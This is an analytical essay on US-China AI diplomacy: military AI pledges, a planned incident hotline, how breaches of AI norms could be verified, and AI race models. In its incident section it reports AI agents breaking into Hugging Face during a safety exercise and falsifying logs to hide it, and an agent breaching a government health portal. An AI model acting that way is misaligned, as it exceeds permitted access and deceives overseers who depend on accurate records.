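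Officials from the endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to compare what they were doing. This meeting is the closest any of these military texts has come to a review, though nobody inspected anything. An early draft also included a provision for states to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the final version.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, which gradually lost the support of the United States and China. About 60 countries, including both of them, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number accepted a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a third summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of them signed its 20 principles, and the United States and China did not.

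In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. Tension between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitate, so the principles may not have been the only problem. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an AI text has involved a real conflict of interest between states, and the two leading military powers did not join.

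The UN has been discussing autonomous weapons for longer. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. A group of governmental experts has met about them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that includes the United States, China and Russia. In 2019 its members agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. That principle is weaker than requiring human control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

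The expert group then took on the harder task of drafting the elements of an "instrument" before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The word leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 to urge the group to finish, with the United States and Russia both against. Such votes put pressure on the minority, but the expert group and the review conference both work by consensus, so the United States or Russia alone can prevent treaty negotiations there.

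In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so both sides have developed drones that steer themselves over the last stretch once a person has picked the target. An army that gave these up would lose more drones before they hit anything. None of the texts clearly forbids such weapons, so their spread does not count as a breach. But it shows that the military reasons for more autonomy can be strong, and that the present promises do little to counter them.

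#### The nuclear promise of 2024

Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting, so its wording is more firmly established than that of many later understandings on AI.

The promise is fairly exact about the final decision but does not cover the steps before it. Software could still detect an apparent attack, judge how likely it was to be real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or refuse. Outsiders also could not use satellites to check whether a human was in control. Neither government has publicly renounced the promise, and no known dispute has tested it. It was probably easy to make, since the United States, Britain and France had already said much the same in 2022, and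 few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them.

#### Two accounts of Shenzhen

After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that would go much further, because it covers military decisions in general. But according to Reuters, he described it in two different ways in the same interview, saying that humans should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

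These are very different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones that choose their own targets. The attack would comply with Bessent's narrower wording because a human was involved in launching it, but it would break the broader wording because no human helped decide whom to strike.

The Chinese account mentions neither an agreement nor military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the two accounts one after the other, but they do not confirm each other.

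No written statement contains the understanding, so either government could later deny promising anything, or claim that its forces were complying with whichever version suited it. Bessent may still have reported a real conversation accurately, and Xinhua may have left out a detail that Beijing did not want to publicise. But neither of Bessent's versions defines which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments do so, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

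### Warning each other about incidents

In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. (An agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, often online.) Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both cases as examples of the danger that led Washington and Beijing to discuss a hotline.

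The obvious fear is that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would then convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. The traces might look much like Volt Typhoon's footholds.

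In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and each government published its own version of the agreement. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

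| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
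| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely except in their name for AI, so the governments evidently negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

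This makes little difference to a channel for incidents, since both sides seem to mean the same technology, but it could matter more in a later agreement. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. If the two governments promised not to build superintelligence, one might think the promise covered current AI systems, and the other that it covered only machines that did not exist yet.

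#### Does the channel work yet?

By early December 2026, nothing public showed that the channel was ready to use. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later The Straits Times reported that the presidents would try to make progress on the idea at their meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of that meeting does not mention the channel.

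The dialogue itself has made more progress. The Chinese commerce ministry said that China and the United States held a first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they had set the next round for 27 November. If that round took place, they kept the only dated commitment in the September agreement.

Before the channel can work, both governments have to decide what to report. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is sensible, but a government receiving a call may not be able to tell which has occurred,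 and an attacker has good reason to call its attack an accident.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials might learn about a runaway agent from the foreign government whose computers it had entered. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

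Rival states can agree to warn each other more easily than they can agree to restrain themselves, because both gain from avoiding a war that neither wants. In this respect, the channel resembles the radio signals in the naval code for unplanned encounters. But a useful warning may also reveal that a company has lost control of a valuable model, or how the loss was discovered, so governments will be tempted to delay warnings and leave out details.

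Opening a line of communication does not ensure that anyone will use it in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had ways to reach each other. At the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they evidently still saw a gap.

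The dialogue is also at risk because it is part of the trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead it, as Global Times reports. This gives it senior leaders and regular attention, but quarrels about tariffs and chips could disrupt it, much as the war in Ukraine ended American and Russian cooperation on ransomware. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

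The two governments still supported the channel two months after agreeing on it, which is an early sign that the agreement is holding. No known incident between them has tested whether they will act on it. Neither has publicly accused the other of failing to give a warning, and neither would have grounds to do so until they define when a warning is required.

### Guardrails without a text

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*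 (2026).

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super". He said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what these guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention them.

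Trump's statements may be consistent, since he could oppose UN rules and still want a private arrangement with the only government he considers a serious competitor. But "guardrails" could mean anything from an agreement on testing models before release to a ban on certain kinds of research. Until someone writes the guardrails down, we cannot tell whether they would limit development at all.

Ten days earlier, Bessent had given a better idea of what American officials had in mind when he told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak reports that he also suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups. All of this could be useful, but comparing test methods would not oblige a company to run a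 test or to hold back a model that failed one.

Some American specialists doubt that the talks can go much further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA).

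As in the repeated game, a government that expects to win open competition has less reason to hold back. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. To China, a mutual slowdown might look like an agreement to stay behind. Chan points out that Trump's confidence in the American lead also makes him more willing to talk. Both effects are plausible, because the leader risks little by talking but could lose its lead by slowing down.

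#### The chip rule of 16 November

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models. The United States already restricted the sale of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department issued new rules to block this remote access.

Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news summary, reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. It dates the requirement from 19 November, the day of the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Head Topics adds that the commerce ministry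 warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that China can still buy under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, though he added that China would then make its own.

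The chip rule limits AI development more directly than any promise the two governments have made. It is quite different from a norm because the United States imposed it on China, which opposes it, and does not accept a matching limit on its own companies. If the rule works, it does so by making it harder for China to build models, whether or not China has agreed to hold back.

The rule also put the first serious strain on the new AI talks. China objected, but Xi still met Trump that week and called for more communication on AI safety. The understanding that they would talk survived a dispute over the conditions under which they compete on AI. This is encouraging for the dialogue but weak evidence about whether guardrails would last, because neither side had to give anything up to keep talking.

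Trump and Xi may have another chance to explain the guardrails at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 4 December that China would be represented, and enikos.gr's *G20* reports that he was expected to meet Xi there.

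## Whether a rival could see that an AI norm was broken

Trump and Xi have not said what their joint guardrails would contain, so nobody can yet say how to check them. The two governments could plausibly agree to warn each other of serious incidents, to test models before release, to keep training runs below a set size, or to limit how much AI systems help build their successors. A rival would notice some of these promises being broken much sooner than others.

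### What a breach would look like

A government breaks a promise to warn a rival by saying nothing. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers might find the traces, and the Chinese government would then know that the United States had not warned it. If the agent did damage only inside the American company that built it, the Chinese government might never find out.

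Testing before release is easier to check because a release is public. Outsiders can look for a published test report and try the model themselves. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), foreign experts can run it on their own computers and test it at length. But if they find a dangerous ability, they can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests, ran poor ones or ignored the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that checks on public products also miss models that a company or an army uses privately. A promise about release wouldn't cover those models anyway.

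A training run above the limit would need thousands of advanced chips for months. A rival could see the building that houses them, but not whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. It would therefore know that the state was able to break the limit, but not whether it had. If the state later released a model that seemed too capable to have been trained within the limit, better algorithms might explain it.

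The fourth promise would be the hardest to check. A company could break it by using a finished model, on chips it already runs, to write code and plan experiments for the next one. Outsiders might notice faster progress or less hiring, but both have many other possible causes. Negotiators would also struggle to define what the promise forbids, because a model that completes a programmer's line of code and one that plans a month of experiments both help to build a successor.

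### What outsiders can measure

A large AI data centre is easy to tell from a warehouse because it has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The research group Epoch AI finds these features in satellite images and uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw. According to its *Methodology*, the group compares this estimate with building permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage.

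The largest AI data center in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share. It had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

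About 80% of the time, these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle probably has between 740 and 1,450 MW. Epoch once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at the Wisconsin site and calculated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The bigger gap is in the coverage of Epoch AI's database, which Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits online. Chinese analysts can read those permits too, so American data centres are probably easier to study from abroad than Chinese ones.

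Epoch AI has still been able to estimate the capacity of one Chinese site. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia 170 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That computing capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks first by computing capacity rather than power.

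Government agencies have better satellites and can intercept messages, so these public figures are roughly the least a rival would know. It is unclear how much more Washington knows. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible count of China's chips, but argues that officials cannot know how China uses computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

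Even an exact figure for a site's size would not reveal a breach, because a satellite photograph would look the same before and after a training run passed the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the two governments agreed to a limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that Epoch uses. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a run using every chip at Horinger would reach the limit in about six months. A run using every chip at a site as large as Colossus 2 would reach it in about 13 days.

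### What leaves few traces

Improvements in algorithms leave the fewest traces, since a researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a model needs no new building. They also weaken any fixed limit on training computation. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁶ within three or four years to keep ruling out models of the same ability.

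A lower limit is harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, says that searching for hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, a threshold about a hundredth the size of New Carlisle. The estimate covers only buildings already identified as data centres. Computation spread over many sites raises the same difficulty.

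Baker and colleagues accept that states cannot prevent training runs of a given size forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do, so states could raise the size limit as chips improve to keep the number of monitored sites manageable.

Outsiders can also see little of a company's internal use of a finished model, because the chips draw power whether they are serving customers or working on the company's own research.

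### What states could agree to show each other

In most proposals from 2025 and 2026, each side would first declare its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for, and the other would then check. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four questions: whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether any other data centres went undeclared.

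The system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. If it had a 90% chance of exposing a breach of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the other side could rely on only about a 20% chance of catching a breach.

| Method | What it would establish | Does it exist today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is, but not what it does | Not between states | Locations and company purchases |
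| On-site inspection | Whether a declared site matches its description and, with instruments, how hard its chips work | Routine at nuclear sites, but not for AI | Equipment, layout and customers' business |
| Records of computation | Whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did | Mostly as designs that need more research | Models, code and data, unless sealed computers do the checking |
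| Mechanisms built into chips | What each chip ran | In part, but probably not securely enough for rivals | Models, code and data, unless the design protects them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Yes, in other fields | Whatever staff know, unless rules narrow the questions |
| National intelligence | Any breach, without the other side's consent | Yes | Whatever spies find, and their methods if a government publishes the evidence |

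The judgements about readiness mostly follow Baker and colleagues, who wrote in July 2025, so some of the technology may have advanced since.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which owners would register their chips with a central regulator and report every sale. If states also controlled who received new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when a country joined. That search would be difficult. Using older Epoch data, *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Smugglers have also brought an unknown number of advanced chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

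The most demanding plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would place declared sites under continuous on-site checks, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these checks could not give enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Few governments would accept such intrusive inspection for a voluntary promise that either side could drop at any time.

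Checking records of computation is more like an audit. A developer would declare the code and data used to produce a model. A small group of computers secured by both sides would repeat part of the training and check that it gave the same result. Meters in the data centre would estimate the total computation done there. If they showed 95 units and the declared jobs added up to 70, the developer would have to explain the other 25.

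Baker and colleagues think inspectors could add much of this equipment to existing data centres. But the measurements would be imprecise, and a close check might need millions of sensors, one for nearly every chip.

A chip could also keep its own records. One existing feature, secure boot, aims to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. That software could then sign a record of the chip's work. Another feature, confidential computing, could let an inspector run a test on a secret model and receive only a pass or a fail. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. That pilot is the closest example here to a working check on a promise to test models. Anthropic took part willingly, but rivals would have to worry that the other side had tampered with the chips. Baker and colleagues expect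 that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions.

People who work on AI systems could expose a breach without any new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. Any of them might report a breach or give it away in an interview, though this depends on how many know about it and how loyal they are. Relying on such people would probably work less well in a country that punishes leaks severely. It would also work less well as AI systems took over more of the research. A company that broke a promise to limit this automation would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential witnesses.

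National intelligence is the method most likely to support a voluntary norm soon, because it needs no agreement, but it is also the least useful for convincing others. A government that learned of a secret training run from a spy could respond privately. If it accused its rival in public, it would face the same demands for proof as governments that blame Russia or China for hacking.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

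Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control centered on a conflict between seeing enough to verify an agreement and revealing too much to a rival. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that this conflict depends partly on the technology. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). States need closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, but if the technology is used throughout the economy, inspectors may learn about much more than the weapon they came to check.

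They sorted 24 military technologies by these two properties.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles | Modest prospects, with close inspection, as with nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Modest prospects, with limited inspection, as with warships | Worst prospects (the "dead zone"), as with cyber weapons and modern space systems |

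States can agree to limit a technology even when its civilian and military uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, yet states accepted inspectors, partly because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Civilian and military space systems also became hard to tell apart, and they came into wide use. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the inspections such a ban needed might disclose too much.

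Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. Their reasoning is strong when applied to a limit on military AI, because the same chips and methods can produce a model for an army or a bank, and a finished model can switch between uses with little change. AI is also spreading through both armed forces and business.

A limit on the size of training runs would avoid part of this problem because inspectors would have to measure how much computation a run used, whether or not it was for an army. This is closer to nuclear inspection, in which officials account for material that a country may lawfully own. But data centres serve many customers and hold valuable secrets, so the fear of exposing them would remain unless sealed computers could do the checking. If such computers work, the "dead zone" label seems too pessimistic for very large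 training runs. It seems about right for a limit on using AI to build its successors, because inspectors would need to know what a company had asked its models to do.

A limit that covers every training run, whatever its purpose, is easier to check, but states may be less willing to accept it. It would restrict a state's companies as well as its army.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to regulate how others use them rather than whether others possess them. The 2022 satellite pledge follows this approach, since it forbids tests that leave debris but does not forbid the weapon itself. Promises to test models before release or to warn of incidents would apply the approach to AI. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

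### What six months undetected could be worth

Slow discovery of a broken norm does more harm when the technology improves quickly. The American research group METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that it had doubled nearer every four months since 2024.

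The threshold formula can show what such progress does to a promise to stop training more capable models. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The two states start level, and the one that keeps its promise makes no progress.
- The cheat keeps improving at the measured rate.
- The other side discovers the breach after six months, about as long as Britain and the EU took to blame Russia for the attack on Poland's energy system, and responds at once.
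- One round lasts six months, so the detection lag, k, is 1.
- Mutual restraint is worth 3 a round (R) and open competition 1 (P), as before.
- The payoff from cheating (T) grows in line with capability, so that a state with models twice as capable gets 6.

If capability doubles every four months, six months is one and a half doublings. The cheat's models can then handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can, and T is 3 × 2.8, or about 8.5. Restraint is the better choice only if d, the weight a state gives to the next round, is at least (8.5 − 3) / (8.5 − 1), or 0.73.

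| Doubling time | Cheat's lead after six months | T | Lowest d if P is 1 | Lowest d if P is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The last column allows for the fact that breaking an AI norm, unlike many other forms of cheating, can still benefit a state after it is caught. A state caught training a forbidden model still has the model, whereas a navy caught harassing ships largely loses its gain once it stops. The state's lead may help it in the competition that follows, which raises its P. If P is 2.5 and capability doubles every four months, d must be at least 0.92. If d is only the chance of another round, the state would have to expect the arrangement to last about six years.

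If the other side noticed the cheating after one month instead of six, the cheat's lead would be only about 19%, even with a doubling time of four months.

Assuming that the honest state's models don't improve exaggerates the cheat's lead. If they improved at half the pace of the cheat's models, the cheat would be ahead by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. The link between task length and payoff is also a guess, since a model that can handle tasks twice as long may not be worth twice as much to a government.

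A state that breaks the norm for six months gains at most six months on its rival. American officials typically put Chinese models just a few months behind American ones, according to The Straits Times. A six-month breach could therefore let China overtake the United States, or let the United States more than double its lead, before the other side responded.

### What a promise to warn requires

Governments can warn each other of AI incidents without inspectors in data centres, but, as Paul Triolo pointed out, companies must first report incidents to their own government. Any delay in those reports also delays the warning to the other government. The Straits Times warns that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

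Scott Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

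Specialists have suggested different thresholds for the two governments to agree on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the health data portal that an OpenAI agent breached had been Chinese rather than Australian, Triolo's threshold would have required a call, but Chan's might not have unless the breach did serious harm.

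A low threshold would produce too many calls, while a high one would leave a government to discover a foreign agent in its networks by itself and guess who had sent it. Governments could have technical staff exchange routine reports and reserve urgent calls for the worst cases. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly.

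With an agreed threshold, each government could check part of the other's record. If an American agent entered a Chinese network, Beijing could compare the time of the intrusion with the time Washington called to report it. Beijing could not check for incidents that stayed inside American companies, but a government is most likely to mistake an agent for an attack when the agent has entered its own country's networks.

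## The argument that voluntary AI norms will fail, premise by premise

Many specialists doubt that a voluntary promise to restrain AI development could survive the rivalry between the United States and China. Their case has four premises:

1. A lead in AI may be decisive, so later punishment does not deter.
2. A breach can stay hidden long enough to matter.
3. Governments will not hold their own companies to the promise.
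4. The terms will lose their meaning as the technology changes.

A promise could fail even if only some of these premises are true. If a lead is decisive and a breach can stay hidden, a government gains by cheating, however well it controls its companies. The promise can also fail when neither government wants to cheat, if companies ignore it or its terms go out of date.

### A race with one winner

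The threat to stop cooperating works only on a government that will still need its rival's cooperation later. A state that could use its AI lead to dominate its rival would not need that cooperation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, assumes that such a lead is possible. In the model, several teams compete once to build the first very powerful AI, so the losers never get a chance to punish the winner.

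Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

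Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, since the difference matters only if the AI is safe. But if there are n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it has now made that victory more dangerous, at a cost of x/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

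s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

When there are two teams and e and µ are both 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows other cases calculated from the model's formulas, with µ still at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
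| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams and, in the cases considered here, when there are more teams. It is also more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cannot be careful without risking its lead.

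The harmful information in the model is about capability, so the result does not necessarily count against letting rivals inspect each other's precautions. The model does not show what would happen if they could, because its teams cannot promise each other anything. Some inspections would reveal capability as well as precautions, since counting a rival's chips also measures its strength.

In a 2023 article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the model's assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead improves the odds of winning by more. Their results on information are more encouraging, because teams that discover they are far apart can relax, though teams that discover they are close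 take more risks.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would act, but if the result carries over, American efforts to keep China behind could make China more willing to take risks.

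#### How decisive a lead would be

All this work describes what follows if the prize is large, but cannot show how large it is. The best reason to expect a decisive lead is that AI systems may soon do much of the research on their successors, so a lead of a few months could grow by itself. Chinese companies are interested in this too. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

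One reason to doubt this premise is that a state that falls behind in AI still has its nuclear weapons, and the leading state would have to be very sure it could disarm its rival. Another is that rivals copy each other. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of competing companies to show that a race slows to the pace of a coordinated one if every company publishes all its findings immediately, because none can get ahead. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some work private.

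If a lead is valuable but not decisive, a state that cheats will still want trade, talks and future agreements with its rival, so the threat of punishment can still deter it. The argument would then apply only to promises that a state can break for a long time without being discovered. But leaders may still race if they mistakenly believe a lead is decisive.

### A danger that both sides share

The usual reply to the first premise is that a government does not win a race if it loses control of its own AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). He said that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the 1950s to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

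Rivals can keep racing even when they share a danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners on safety even though a disaster would be equally bad for all of them. The result can be different if the danger is large compared with the enmity between teams.

If two states with the same values as the teams both hold back, each has an even chance of eventually winning with a safe AI, which is worth 1 − e/2. If one races alone, it wins for certain but causes a disaster with probability q, so racing is worth 1 − q. Racing alone is therefore better only if q is below e/2. A state would break its promise at any risk of disaster below 50% when e is 1, but only at a risk below 20% when e is 0.4.

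Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. But if its rival is racing anyway, and the risk is the same with one racer or two, a state still does better by racing too. Either restraint or racing can therefore last, depending on what each state expects of the other. Voluntary norms are much more promising here, because a state that wants to hold back needs only reassurance that its rival will too.

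This reply therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is and how much they would hate to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not bear to fall behind. Similarly, according to Gan's summary of work by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies can keep racing permanently when the risk is low but not when it is high.

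Governments that agree about the danger may still not cooperate. An article on China-US Focus argues that shared concerns have rarely led to practical cooperation on AI, because each side first asks whether a proposal favours the other. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. CNA reports that *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead.

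#### What the incidents of 2026 add

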